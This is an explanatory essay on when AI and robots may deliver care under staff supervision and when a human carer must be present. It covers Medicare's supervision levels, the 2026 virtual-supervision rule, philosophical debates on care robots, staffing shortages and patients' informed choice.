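# When AI may deliver care under staff supervision, and when a person must be in the room

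## Being present and overseeing: what the terms mean

A caring task is help that someone receives because of illness, disability, age or distress, such as a night check, a meal or a therapy session. A person used to do this work, usually in the same room as the recipient. Software, sensors and robots can now do parts of it while staff supervise from down the corridor or from another town. Care providers therefore have to decide, for each task, whether supervision is enough or someone must be in the room. The usual terms ("remote", "supervised", "human in the loop") are so loose that two people can agree on them while picturing quite different care for the patient.

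### One night check, done six ways

The hourly night check is a simple example. A carer checks whether the patient is in bed and breathing normally, and acts if something is wrong. She can do this at the bedside, over a video link, or by relying on a sensor that alerts her. Some psychiatric wards have tried bedroom cameras for these checks.

Physical presence means that a human carer is in the same room as the person receiving care and can see, speak to and touch them. The carer can notice things that no sensor was installed to detect, such as the smell of vomit or a hand that has gone cold, and can deal with them herself. A carer who checks for two minutes every hour during the night leaves that person alone for the other 58 minutes.

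Remote presence means that a human carer interacts with the recipient live, by video or telephone. If a patient wakes and is frightened, a carer on video can talk to him, but she needs a colleague in the building to turn him on his side. How well a video check works therefore depends on the arrangements for sending that colleague.

A human does the check both at the bedside and on video. In oversight, the human is instead responsible for an automated process and can correct or stop it, but doesn't necessarily deal with the recipient. Oversight takes four forms.

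Approval before action is oversight in which a human must accept each of the system's proposals before it reaches the recipient. Suppose the software has recorded steady breathing since midnight and proposes skipping the 3 a.m. visit to let the patient sleep. The visit goes ahead unless the carer agrees to drop it. This protects the patient against bad proposals but not against missing ones. If the software fails to detect that his breathing has slowed, it proposes nothing for the carer to review.

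In live watching, software assesses the patient while a carer monitors the software as it works and can step in. On a video round, the carer assesses the patient directly. Both may use the same equipment, and they are hard to tell apart for a patient who sleeps through the night. During live watching, a patient who wakes may find that nobody speaks to him, because that is not part of the carer's job.

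Response to alerts means that a human attends only when the system signals a problem. When there is no alert, the patient may be well or the sensor may have come unplugged, and the carer at her desk cannot tell which unless the system also reports its own faults. Review afterwards means that a human checks records after the care has been given, such as when a manager reads the night's log in the morning.

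| Arrangement | What the human can perceive | What the human can do | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Whatever the senses give at the bedside, smell and touch included | Speak, touch, lift, give first aid, call others | Seconds, while the carer is in the room |
| Remote presence | What the camera frames and the microphone picks up; by telephone, sound alone | Speak to the patient, send a colleague | Speech at once; touch when the colleague arrives |
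| Approval before action | The proposal and the data that come with it | Accept, change or refuse it | Before the action, while the patient waits |
| Live watching | The feed or readings as they arrive | Interrupt the system, send a colleague | Seconds to interrupt, if the watcher is looking at that patient; longer for touch |
| Response to alerts | The alert, then whatever the carer finds on opening the feed or the door | Silence or override the system, go to the patient | Time to detect, plus time to notice, plus the walk |
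| Review afterwards | The record | Change the settings or the care plan, follow up with the patient | Hours or days, too late for the event itself |

Oversight can still bring help sooner on average. Suppose a patient falls at a random time during an eight-hour night. If a carer checks the bedside every hour and never overlooks a fall, the patient waits thirty minutes on average and an hour at most. Suppose instead that a sensor detects 95 falls in 100 and brings a carer within five minutes, but nobody checks the room before morning. The average wait is then 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 240, or about 17 minutes. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The average wait is shorter with the sensor, but the five patients in a hundred whom it misses lie on the floor for four hours on average and for as long as eight. A single bedside check halfway through the night would halve their wait.

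### Medicare's three levels of supervision

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays for tests and treatments that staff carry out under a physician's supervision, so it has had to define how near the supervisor must be. Its definitions for diagnostic tests are in paragraph (b)(3) of 42 CFR 410.32 (eCFR, *§ 410.32 Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*).

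Under general supervision, the physician has overall direction and control of the procedure but need not be present while others perform it. The physician remains responsible for training the staff and maintaining the equipment. Portable x-rays in a patient's home fall under this level. Direct supervision, in an office setting, requires the physician to be in the suite and "immediately available" to help or give instructions throughout the service, but not necessarily in the room. Personal supervision requires the physician to be in the room during the procedure.

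Every test under this rule needs at least general supervision. If a test requires direct or personal supervision, the supervisor must provide it throughout. A test without the required supervision is not "reasonable and necessary" under the regulation, so Medicare does not pay for it. These rules set conditions for payment and are not findings about safety.

The term "direct" supervision can mislead, because the supervising physician may sit two doors away and never see the patient. The 2024 text of California's hospital rules (California Code of Regulations, *Section 70065*) likewise uses "direct" for a supervisor in the same building, and reserves "immediate" for one who is physically present during the task.

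Medicare's definition of direct supervision changed on 1 January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had let supervisors appear by video during the COVID-19 pandemic and had extended that permission through the end of 2025. The law firm Reed Smith's *CMS makes permanent virtual direct supervision for diagnostic tests* (2025) reports that CMS made the permission permanent in a rule of 31 October 2025. A supervisor can now be "immediately available" through live two-way video, but not through audio alone. A physician on the telephone would therefore count as remotely present in the sense defined above but would not meet Medicare's test. Another law firm's note, Venable's *Permanent Changes to the CMS Definition of Physician Direct Supervision* (2026), reports that the aims included improving access to care and relieving a short-staffed workforce while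 maintaining patient safety.

Besides diagnostic tests, the change covers "incident-to" services (work that staff do as part of a physician's treatment) and pulmonary, cardiac and intensive cardiac rehabilitation, according to AAPC, an association of medical coders. The main exception concerns surgery. Each procedure on Medicare's fee schedule carries an indicator of how much follow-up the fee includes, and video supervision is not enough for those marked 010 or 090. Center for Connected Health Policy's *Final 2026 Physician Fee Schedule* (2025) explains that 010 denotes a minor procedure with a ten-day follow-up period, and 090 denotes major surgery with a ninety-day period. Procedures with no follow-up period carry neither mark, so the exception does not apply to them. The rule does not define when video is adequate for the services that remain eligible, and AAPC reports that CMS wants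 practitioners to use professional judgement about the right supervision in each case.

Personal supervision did not change, because the words about video appear only in the definition of direct supervision. But under an older provision in § 410.32, when a certified radiologist assistant or radiology practitioner assistant performs a test that would otherwise need the physician in the room, the physician may provide direct supervision instead, as far as state law allows. Combined with the new definition, this seems to let the physician supervise such a test by video. The reasoning is that the physician can be further away when the person beside the patient is better qualified.

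### Who is left with the patient

That reasoning holds only if a person is beside the patient, and Medicare's rules on supervised work are written on that assumption. The definition of general supervision refers to the "nonphysician personnel who actually perform the diagnostic procedure". The parallel rule on incident-to services, § 410.26 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), refers to "auxiliary personnel". The 2026 change affected where the supervisor could be but not where the worker had to be.

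Cardiac rehabilitation, a programme of supervised exercise for people with heart disease, shows why the difference between being present and overseeing matters. A patient walks on a treadmill with an exercise specialist next to him and a physician on a screen. He turns grey and stops answering. The specialist stops the belt, lowers him to the floor and starts first aid, while the physician tells her what to do next. If an AI coach replaces the specialist, the physician is no longer advising someone at the patient's side but is the only person watching, and nobody in the room can catch the patient. A brochure could still describe both sessions as "supervised by a physician through live video".

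General supervision is looser, because the physician need not even be on a screen. Section 410.26 already allows it for behavioural health services that auxiliary personnel provide, and CMS is adding health and well-being coaching in its final payment rule for 2027. The counsellor or coach may then be the only person in contact with the patient during the session. If software took over the conversation and the supervision stayed the same, the patient could go through the session without any human contact.

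A patient can be alone in a room even when no AI is involved. For teaching physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents (doctors in specialist training), to supervise by video, Medicare's agency, CMS, has required a three-way telehealth visit with the teaching physician, resident and patient each in a different place. In July 2026, CMS proposed also allowing video supervision when either doctor is with the patient, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *The CMS Releases CY27 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*. The patient in a three-way visit has remote presence, meaning that nobody can touch him but two people can hear him and answer. In an AI session where staff only respond to alerts or review the session afterwards, he has neither someone who can touch him nor someone listening who can answer.

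Medicare pays for remote physiologic monitoring even though no worker is with the patient. The patient uses a device at home, such as a blood pressure cuff, that sends readings to clinical staff. The American Medical Association's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026) dates the first payments to 2019. The staff who handle the readings work under general supervision and need not be on the practice's premises. National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027* describes the conditions in the November 2026 rule. From January 2027, the practitioner must start the monitoring at a face-to-face visit, in person or by telehealth, and from 2029 the staff must be direct employees of the practitioner or the practice. Until 2029, practices can still use contractors, but CMS stressed that the practitioner has to stay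 meaningfully involved and should not bill for monitoring that lacks oversight.

The cuff adds to the contact a patient at home has with the clinic, because it takes a measurement between visits, when he would usually have had no nurse with him anyway. A sensor that replaces the hourly round in the night check removes the one time each hour that a person came in, so the cuff is not a precedent for it.

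The phrase "a human in the loop" does not distinguish between these situations. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts, and a human is in the loop if they have some part in that cycle. That includes a nurse who approves each message before a chatbot sends it, a carer at the bedside who can see the sensor's readings on a tablet and overrule them, and, on a generous reading, a manager who goes through the sensor log on Monday morning. Only the carer is with the patient, yet a provider could use the phrase in good faith for all three. To learn what the patient gets, a relative or an inspector would have to ask who is with the patient, what the overseer can see and stop, and how many minutes it would take someone to reach the patient.

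Being present with a patient and overseeing the AI that treats him can be separate jobs. For example, a care assistant might sit beside a patient while a pump gives him a drug at a rate set by software. The assistant can comfort him and call for help, but only a pharmacist across town, who has never met him, can change the rate. A legal duty to keep AI under human oversight concerns the pharmacist's power over the pump, so the provider could fully meet it with no one at the bedside.

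## What a person in the room contributes to care

If a pharmacist across town controls the patient's pump, a manager looking for savings might question the need for a care assistant at the bedside. To decide, the manager would have to list everything the assistant does during the task, including things that appear in no job description, and work out who or what else could do each of them. *‘You don’t know what you’ve got ‘til it’s gone’*, a 2018 Power to Persuade essay on robots in care services, warns that a service that skips this step can accidentally lose part of a task's value.

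### Five things a carer does

Suppose a carer washes an 85-year-old woman every morning. The carer does the physical work of washing her, notices things nobody asked about, is responsible for what happens, keeps her company and recognises her as a person.

Lifting, soaping and drying are physical work, and machines can do some of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing* (Stokes and Palmer, 2020) mentions bathtubs that soap and shower the bather automatically, the feeding robot My Spoon, and Robear, a robot that lifts people. A carer on a video link can't do any of this work herself. But if a machine can do a task such as soaping safely, that task is no reason to keep a carer in the room.

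Noticing problems is harder to hand over. During the wash the carer may see a new bruise, feel that the skin over a heel is hot, or hear that the woman is slurring her words. A camera with recent software, or a carer on video, can catch some of this, but only within the frame. Software does sometimes perceive more than people do, and Stokes and Palmer cite a system that outdoes them at detecting facial expressions as short as a thirtieth of a second. But the carer in the room can follow up at once by looking under the towel, touching the heel and asking how the bruise got there. If a machine takes over the wash, somebody has to put the skin check on the rota as a separate job, because it will no longer happen as part of the wash.

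If hot water scalds a patient, someone has to explain what went wrong, apologise and prevent it from happening again. Stokes and Palmer argue that a machine cannot take on this responsibility as a nurse does, because a nurse understands what it means to fail a patient and feels guilt or regret when she does. This part of care therefore needs a person, but that person need not be in the room, just as Medicare's general supervision does not require the physician to be present. Oversight can be enough if the overseer knows what is going on and has the power to change it.

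Keeping the woman company means being someone she can talk to, or be quiet with. Recognising her as a person means, for example, fetching the blue cardigan because she wants that one. A carer on video can do much of both, although someone else has to fetch the cardigan. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can do either.

### Valued for the result, or for the doing

*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) proposes a method for deciding which parts of a task to hand over. The method, called the nature-of-activities approach, comes from a debate about performance-enhancing technology in areas such as sport. It starts from a distinction between two kinds of activity.

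People value a goal-directed activity for a result they could in principle reach by other means. The paper's examples are surgery, where the point is to restore the patient to health, and everyday driving, where the point is to get somewhere. The value of a practice-oriented activity lies partly in how people do it and who does it, as with sport, reading fiction and spending time with friends. A runner on a track isn't trying to get to a place. A reader who looks up the plot learns the story without having read the novel. Friends who meet for a drink could send each other their news and quench their thirst at home, but they meet to spend time together.

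A machine that achieves the result of a goal-directed activity more safely is usually an improvement, but one that replaces a practice-oriented activity may remove what people valued. Most care has both aspects, so the next step is to describe the task more closely. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man moving a handle up and down can truthfully be described as pumping water, contracting his muscles, tapping out a rhythm or doing his job. Descriptions also differ in how much detail they include. Described coarsely, children in a courtyard and professionals in an NBA final are both playing basketball, but it is natural to say they are playing different games once the description includes the differences in rules, skill and training.

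Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe apply this to lifting a patient out of bed. Described coarsely, the task is to lift her at a certain angle, speed and force and put her down safely in a wheelchair. A finer description includes that she is vulnerable during the lift and has to learn to trust the person lifting her. That trust matters later, when she has to be honest about her symptoms or take her medicine. The carer can also make eye contact with her and assess her physical and neurological state. Both descriptions are legitimate, and patients differ over which one fits. A woman who just wants to reach the wheelchair may prefer a machine she controls, while another may refuse the machine even if it is safer. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would leave this choice to the patient, though they accept that a nursing home cannot meet every preference.

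The paper's other example is collecting urine from children having chemotherapy, so that a laboratory can test it for toxins from the drugs. These toxins can pass through skin, and nurses often don't have time to put on protective clothing. The nurse has to be attentive to the child, but she can do that without handling the urine, so the two parts of the task can be physically separated. The paper describes a hypothetical robot, the "wee-bot", that would travel to the child's room and wait for the nurse to confirm that she is there. It would then collect the sample from the toilet or a waste bin and bring it to her, and she would decide whether to send it to the laboratory or have the robot analyse it.

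The wee-bot's design ensures that a nurse is nearby and responsible for the sample. It does less to ensure that the child has company, because the nurse may be waiting outside the bathroom or even the bedroom. Whether she goes in and talks to the child depends on her and on how many other children she has to see.

A more general difficulty is that someone has to choose how to describe the task. Surgery looks goal-directed if the description covers only the operation, but less so if it includes the conversation in which a frightened patient decides to trust the surgeon. A provider that wants to cut costs can describe almost any task coarsely enough for a machine to do it. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe rely on the recipient's view of the task to prevent this, and they add that human care has to remain affordable and available, or the recipient will have no real choice.

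### A bath that cleans and gives company

The woman's morning wash is a good test of the method because it gets her clean and may also be her longest conversation of the day. Suppose, using invented times, that the wash takes a carer 25 minutes and a machine could do all of it except the five minutes of helping her in and out. The provider could then arrange the morning in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | When she has company | When a carer could spot a new sore | Carer's time |
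|---|---|---|---|
| The carer washes her | During the wash | During the wash | 25 minutes |
| The machine washes her and the carer stays | During the wash | During the wash, if the carer looks | 25 minutes |
| The machine washes her and the carer has tea with her afterwards | Over tea | While helping her in and out | 25 minutes |
| The machine washes her and the carer comes back only if it signals a problem | While getting in and out | While helping her in and out | 5 minutes |

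All four arrangements get her clean, but only the last saves staff time, by removing the 20 minutes of company. The other three may still be worth having, because a machine could reduce the strain on the carer's back, and a woman who finds it humiliating to be naked in front of a stranger might much prefer to talk over tea. For her, washing is goal-directed and talking is practice-oriented, so separating them improves both.

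Even so, providers have a practical reason to be cautious about separating conversation from the wash. On a busy morning a carer can skip the tea and nobody will record that anything is missing, but she still has to do the wash. As long as the conversation happens then, the woman is guaranteed time with someone because she has to be washed. A provider that separates the two has to protect the time for conversation in some other way, such as by putting it on the rota.

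Stokes and Palmer favour having the carer stay. In feeding, for example, they would let a robot bring food to the patient's mouth, but by default they want a human there for conversation or company.

### Contact that comes with the work

In *In the hands of machines?*, Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), a philosopher and an aged-care consultant in Australia, worry mainly that if robots take over physical work, older people will lose the human contact that comes with it. They write that many frail older people have regular contact only with the people who lift, shower, dress and feed them or clean their rooms. According to official figures from 1999 that they cite, older Australians who lived alone spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner could therefore deprive such a person of one of her few conversations of the week, even though hardly anyone would describe vacuuming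 as care.

Sparrow and Sparrow also think that dealing with staff gives people some control over their lives. When a woman tells the cleaner where she wants her armchair, another person treats her wish as something that matters. A robot could move the chair to the same place, but they doubt that she would experience this as exercising her autonomy, because nobody would have recognised her wish. This objection would apply much less if a person listened to her over video and had the chair moved, because a human would still have heard her.

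Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) imagine a care home in which robots do all the washing, feeding, monitoring and entertaining, and residents never have to speak to anyone except visitors and each other. Sparrow and Sparrow call this a dystopia. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) argues that we should judge such a home by objective elements of welfare and not by how happy the residents are, so a survey showing contented residents wouldn't change his mind. Anyone who thinks welfare consists of how a life feels from the inside will reject that standard, and this disagreement about welfare isn't specific to robots.

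Sharkey and Sharkey (2014), in *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?*, ask readers whether they would like to be left exclusively in the care of robots. The word "exclusively" is important, because Amanda Sharkey sees some benefit in robot care. In an academic paper of the same year, which Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe discuss, she accepts that robots can protect older people's dignity in one respect, because they don't become rude from tiredness or overwork. She fears that people whom robots mostly look after will lose access to human companionship.

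This concern is about how much human contact a person has in a week, so a provider can't address it by assessing tasks one at a time. Each substitution might be harmless if other tasks still bring a carer into the room. But a provider that approved the washing machine, the feeding robot and the night sensor on that assumption would end up close to Sparrow and Sparrow's dystopia without having chosen it. To avoid this, it would need to track how many hours each resident spends with people.

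Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, begin instead from a person's right to run her own life. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a home robot for older people, and they name six values such a robot should promote: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, they normally put autonomy first. They would let a man get up if he would rather risk a week of bruises than sit still or use a walker. They think someone who dislikes all the company on offer could intelligibly choose isolation, and that a chat with the cleaner benefits a woman only if she wants to chat.

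This is a good reply to anyone who would impose company on people for their own good. But Sorell and Draper are writing about people who live at home and have mental capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it must be made. A resident whose care home has replaced her morning carer with a machine hasn't chosen to be alone, so the priority Sorell and Draper give to autonomy counts against what the home did.

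### Whether a machine can be company

Sorell and Draper also think that a machine can stop someone from feeling alone, which they call "presence". A child who would probably feel alone with only her bed there probably won't if she has a familiar cuddly toy, even one that years of handling have reduced to a lump of cloth. Care-O-bot, the robot in their project, goes further than the toy, since it moves around with its user, reacts to her commands and appears to take an interest in what she is doing. Sorell and Draper report that it kept older people from feeling alone when they spent short periods with it in an experimental home. Some could imagine becoming attached to it.

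Presence in this sense depends on how the person receiving care feels rather than on where the carer is. Sorell and Draper say this kind of presence is far from sufficient for care. They are not sure that a humanoid robot is the best way to provide it, since simpler robots combined with regular video visits might reduce loneliness more for less money. They allow that visits in person might be best of all, though these take a lot of time and money.

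Sparrow and Sparrow think that giving people robot companions is akin to deception, because the supposed benefits depend on people believing that the robot is something it isn't. *Robots Like Me* (2018) describes one such companion, the "geriatric robot" that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck imagined more than three decades earlier. The robot would ask an old person to repeat the same stories about the children and the past, and their description ends with "And it means it." If the robot didn't mean it, the person would be mistaken in thinking that someone was listening.

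Taking comfort from a robot doesn't always require being deceived by it, since a child can take comfort from a toy rabbit she knows is a toy. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 248 publications, some of which describe the risk of deception as greatest when a robot looks like a human or an animal and the user has dementia. That seems right, because such a user may be unable to keep in mind that the robot is a machine.

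Supervised care can also create a different false belief. A man who talks to a machine every evening may think a nurse is listening, when she reads a summary on Monday morning. The provider can prevent this mistake by telling him who hears what and when, if he can remember it.

Another of Sparrow and Sparrow's objections would apply even if nobody were deceived. Friends and pets have their own needs, which make them unpredictable and often inconvenient, and this is part of what makes them engaging. Some robot pets imitate this neediness by sulking when their owners neglect them. But sellers advertise robot pets as less trouble than real ones, and owners can turn them off when they have had enough. Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that anyone can have a meaningful relationship with something so completely under their control. This objection doesn't depend on the state of the technology, unlike their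 2006 claim that no existing robot could hold an adult's interest for more than a few hours.

### Care as a relationship between people

Stokes and Palmer rely partly on the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divides caring into four components. The carer is attentive to another person's needs, takes responsibility for meeting them and is competent to do so. The recipient then responds to the care, which shows whether it has met the need. A machine can be superficially attentive, for example by detecting that a patient is in pain. Stokes and Palmer argue that attentiveness in Tronto's sense also requires some conception of what it is like to be in the patient's position, which current AI lacks.

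Non-specialists have reached a similar view. *Improving Inclusivity in Robotics Design* (2022) describes workshops in which participants discussed how it felt when someone cared for them. They thought of it as "giving and receiving", and seemed to agree that only human interaction could produce it. The workshops were about robot design, so they don't show how common the view is among patients.

Stokes and Palmer hold that carers express care above all through touch and presence. A caring touch can give comfort and security and help a confused patient stay oriented. Their account of presence follows the nursing researcher Lennart Fredriksson, who distinguishes "being there" from "being with". A nurse who is there for a patient responds when he needs something, in a pattern of question and answer. Being with him is more like a gift and an invitation, in which she acknowledges his suffering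 and helps him look for a way through it.

From this, Stokes and Palmer conclude that, by default, a human should be in the room for any care that is both direct and fundamental. Direct care involves interacting with the patient, for example by giving medication or counselling someone who is grieving. Fundamental care covers basic physical and psychological needs, including food, washing, sleep, breathing, pain relief and dignity. They allow exceptions when the patient prefers a machine, or the facility is short of staff or has an emergency. Fetching supplies is neither direct nor fundamental, so a machine can do it and leave the nurse more time with patients. When staff meet a fundamental need indirectly, away from the patient, human oversight may be enough.

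This rule has a loophole. A nurse who goes to a bedside to check a sleeping patient's breathing is giving direct and fundamental care, so by default the rule requires her to be there. If the ward installs a sensor, staff can do the same check from a desk, and it arguably becomes indirect care that needs only oversight. A provider could then use the sensor to justify removing the nurse. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to the task as it was before automation.

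The argument also doesn't show that the human must be in the room. A nurse on a video link is conscious, can take responsibility and can respond to what the patient tells her, so she has the capacities that machines are said to lack. But she can't touch the patient. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* (2024), a study of a care robot, describes a tradition in medical sociology that defines care as "body work", which involves hands-on activity and requires the carer and patient to be in the same place. The study itself agrees with feminist writers who deny that human-to-human care is superior to care through a machine.

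Coghlan (2021), in *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care*, gives a fuller account of what a human body adds. He distinguishes functional care, such as lifting or taking a temperature, from affective care, such as reassurance, which aims to influence how someone feels. Humanistic care is a special form of affective care in which the carer conveys, perhaps only by a look or by holding a hand, that she too is vulnerable and will die. Coghlan takes the idea from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who wanted clinicians to see the patient as a fellow traveller through illness. A dog can comfort a sick person and may even show empathy, but on Coghlan's account it cannot express this shared vulnerability and mortality.

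One of his examples shows that being in the room isn't enough. Nurses who treated Ebola patients had to wear full protective equipment. Patients couldn't see the nurses' faces, which especially distressed children isolated from their families, and the nurses could touch patients only through gloves. One nurse wrote that she sometimes felt trapped inside the body of a robot. A video call would have shown those children a face, though nobody could have held their hands through it. They quite possibly needed both the nurse in her suit and someone on a screen.

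Coghlan doesn't completely rule out humanistic care from machines. He imagines a very humanlike robot that puts a hand on the shoulder of someone who is suffering. The robot feels nothing, but the person might find consolation in the gesture because it evokes what a human would mean by it. Coghlan regards this as a secondary kind of humanistic care, since its meaning depends on the human kind, and he accepts that there may be ethical objections to using it.

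Others object to treating human care as the standard. Coghlan discusses Amelia DeFalco, who argues that robots such as Paro, a furry mechanical seal, offer a relationship in which people can give care as well as receive it. He replies by citing a review of research in which patients and their families consistently ranked compassion among their greatest healthcare needs. But the same review found that professionals often fail to meet this need. A carer in the room may lack the time or inclination to be compassionate, so her presence makes compassion possible but does not guarantee it.

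### What "human contact" stands for

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh includes "a significant amount of human contact" in a list of ten features of good care. In a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher objects that this feature unfairly excludes care robots, because it does so without any account of what they would get wrong. He thinks four other features on the list explain most of the appeal of human contact: good care attends to emotions as well as the body, it involves relatives and friends as well as professionals, the carer finds the work meaningful at least some of the time, and the carer has practical skill as well as textbook knowledge.

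Danaher's suggestion helps with the choice between physical presence and oversight, because some of these features require a person in the room and others don't. A daughter on a video call can give her father something that an agency nurse at his bedside can't, but the skill of turning him without hurting him can't be used over video. A provider that requires human contact without saying what it is for might believe that a stranger sitting silently in the room meets the requirement.

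Coeckelbergh accepts some uses of machines in care. As Coghlan reports, he separates "shallow" care, which is roughly functional care, from "deep" care, in which the carer also responds with empathy or concern, and he holds that both can be good care. He accepts that robots may help when they are only tools used by a carer. Sorell and Draper also cite him on the possibility that technology will change what isolation means. People who have kept up friendships online since they were young may feel less lonely in old age than those for whom a screen is a poor substitute. However, Coeckelbergh objects to a machine that seems to the people involved to have taken over the carer's role, because they will then expect a concern from it that it doesn't have.

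Danaher doubts that concern of this kind matters in the way Coeckelbergh thinks. He argues that nobody can observe another person's inner life, so we judge even human carers by how they behave. A robot that behaved just as a good carer does could therefore fill the same role. He conceded in 2017 that robots were unlikely to manage this in the near future. In the meantime, he expects them to complement human relationships in many cases. Experiments on the empathy people attribute to AI in conversation have since tested part of his idea.

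Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, disagrees that the appearance of emotion is enough. If it were, he argues, we might have to approve of a sociopath who plays the part of a caring nurse. For care ethicists, empathy is a "felt acknowledgment of mutual vulnerability", and a machine has no vulnerability to acknowledge. Respess would allow robots into care work as apprentices, without assuming that they will ever care well.

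A hypothetical case shows what divides them. A widower's night carer has always been kind to him, but he then learns that she felt nothing for him and was following a script. Most people would probably say he has lost something, even though her behaviour was perfect. This makes Danaher's position hard to accept for company and recognition. It doesn't count against his position for washing and lifting, where the widower would have had what he needed. Coeckelbergh worries that modern care organisations already push human carers into scripted, assembly-line work. A home that gives its carers six minutes per resident has removed much of what these philosophers value, even if it uses no robots.

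### When there are too few carers

Many people who accept all of this still support machine care because they think the alternative is no care. If nobody is available to sit with a patient or wash him, a machine supervised by a nurse is better than nothing, even if a carer in the room would be better. Stokes and Palmer quote a version of this argument from Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), who would tolerate wide use of AI carers as long as these "are not inferior to whatever human caregivers are available". Leineweber and colleagues quote an author who makes a similar point about pandemics. If older people would otherwise be isolated, sociable robots don't take human companionship away from them and may provide some companionship.

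The comparison is fair when nobody involved in the decision could get a carer to the patient in time. A hospital in an epidemic can't find nurses who are safe from infection, and a ward where two staff fall ill at midnight has to manage with the remaining staff until morning. The comparison is also fair for a person at home who would have been alone between visits anyway, like the patient with the blood pressure cuff. Stokes and Palmer's exception for staff shortages fits these cases because they expect AI to take over core caring tasks only occasionally.

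Even then, machine care may not be better than no care. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that a robot that breaks down while giving intimate physical help would be worse than no help at all. If a machine drops a patient while moving him to his wheelchair, he would have been better off staying in bed. Supervision helps only if the supervisor can get someone to him in time. A shortage of people to wash him also justifies only a machine that washes him. He will still need company, which the provider may find easier to arrange than washing, for instance through a volunteer or a video call from his family.

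The comparison is misleading when the provider that makes it also sets the number of staff. Sparrow and Sparrow distinguish two ways to use the labour that a robot saves. A home can keep the same number of staff and give residents better care, which is hard to object to, or it can look after the same number of residents with fewer staff, which reduces human contact. They predict that homes will cut staff whatever the designers intend, because staff accounted for 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs at the time, and the homes had little scope to raise their income. They had no data on homes that had introduced robots. Sorell and Draper say it isn't always easy to tell whether telecare, the sensors and alarms that let people stay in their own homes, has to increase isolation.

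The invented bath times show how the mistake can arise. In a home with 24 residents, a machine that saves 20 minutes per bath saves 480 minutes a day, or one eight-hour shift. The home can spend those hours on tea and conversation, and each resident has as much company as before. Or it can abolish the shift, and each resident loses 20 minutes of company a day. A year later, an inspector asks why a machine washes everyone. The manager replies that without the machine nobody would be there to wash them. That is true, but only because the home abolished the shift. A fair comparison would be with the staffing the home had, or could have had, before it bought the machine.

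Many cases lie between the midnight emergency and the abolished shift. A home may have advertised for carers for six months and found none at the wage it can pay. If a government sets the home's fees, the government can change that wage but the manager can't. The manager may therefore be right to use the machine this winter. A minister who cites the same shortage to justify funding machines for the next ten years is comparing them with a staffing level that the government partly decided. Sparrow and Sparrow note that aged-care nurses in Australia earned up to 25% less than nurses in acute hospitals. A shortage at that wage doesn't show that nobody would do the work for higher pay.

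Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe warn that once care institutions have introduced robots on a large scale, they may use them regardless of what individual residents prefer. A provider that replaces a carer because of a staff shortage could guard against this by recording which shifts it failed to fill and what it offered workers to take them. It could also set a date on which it must either bring the carer back or justify the replacement again.

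## Asking the person who receives the care

A manager may know which parts of the morning wash a machine could do without knowing whether the resident wants it to do them. The resident's answer is only useful if she understands what she is agreeing to and has another option. She might say yes because she likes the machine or because she is tired of waiting for a carer.

### What makes the choice real

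Suppose a care home offers a man a choice between a carer who looks in every two hours at night and a bedroom sensor that alerts staff. To choose, he needs to know whether the sensor takes pictures, whether anyone looks at them, and how long a carer would take to reach him after an alert. If staff only tell him they will be "monitoring" him, he may believe somebody is watching over him when nobody is, or he may undress in front of a camera without realising that a stranger can see him.

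He also needs a human alternative that he can actually get. Suppose he rings for help to reach the toilet, and the home tells him that a machine can come now or a carer in 45 minutes. He takes the machine. His choice is sensible and the home should respect it, but it shows only that he would rather not wait. If the home reports such choices as a preference for the machine, it is measuring its own staff shortage. *Does Humanness Matter?* (Mihailov and Wangmo, 2025) retells the story of a 92-year-old woman in a nursing home who felt she had lost her dignity because she had to wait for staff to change her nappies. A machine that came at once might well have been better for her than the wait, but a carer who came at once would have been too.

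A home could learn more by making the waits for a carer and for the machine equal for a fortnight and recording what residents choose. Sometimes this isn't possible because no carer is available. Residents can then refuse the machine only by going without care, so their agreement is weak evidence that they wanted it. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, a researcher at Oxford, warns in *Expert Comment* that people may lose access to compassionate human support if providers treat technology as the answer to staff shortages without also investing in people.

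The man also needs a way to change his mind without going through the machine, such as a button that rings in the staff room or a weekly visit from a carer who asks how he is getting on. A voice-controlled device that can't recognise his slurred speech when he asks for water won't recognise it when he asks for a carer. He should know what will happen if he asks to go back to a carer. If he would have to join the end of a waiting list, he would be unwise to try the machine.

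### What people say they want

Mihailov and Wangmo draw on interviews with 27 people aged 65 or over, 17 relatives who cared for an older person and 23 professional carers in German-speaking Switzerland. The interviews covered several technologies, including Pepper, a humanoid robot that can hold a simple conversation. Many participants described Pepper as cold and doubted that anyone could have a relationship with it. They were happier for it to fetch and carry things. One older person would accept food and tablets from a robot but wanted people to deal with anything personal. The researchers looked for participants through care homes, meal services, social media and personal contacts, so the interviews show people's reasons but not how common each view is.

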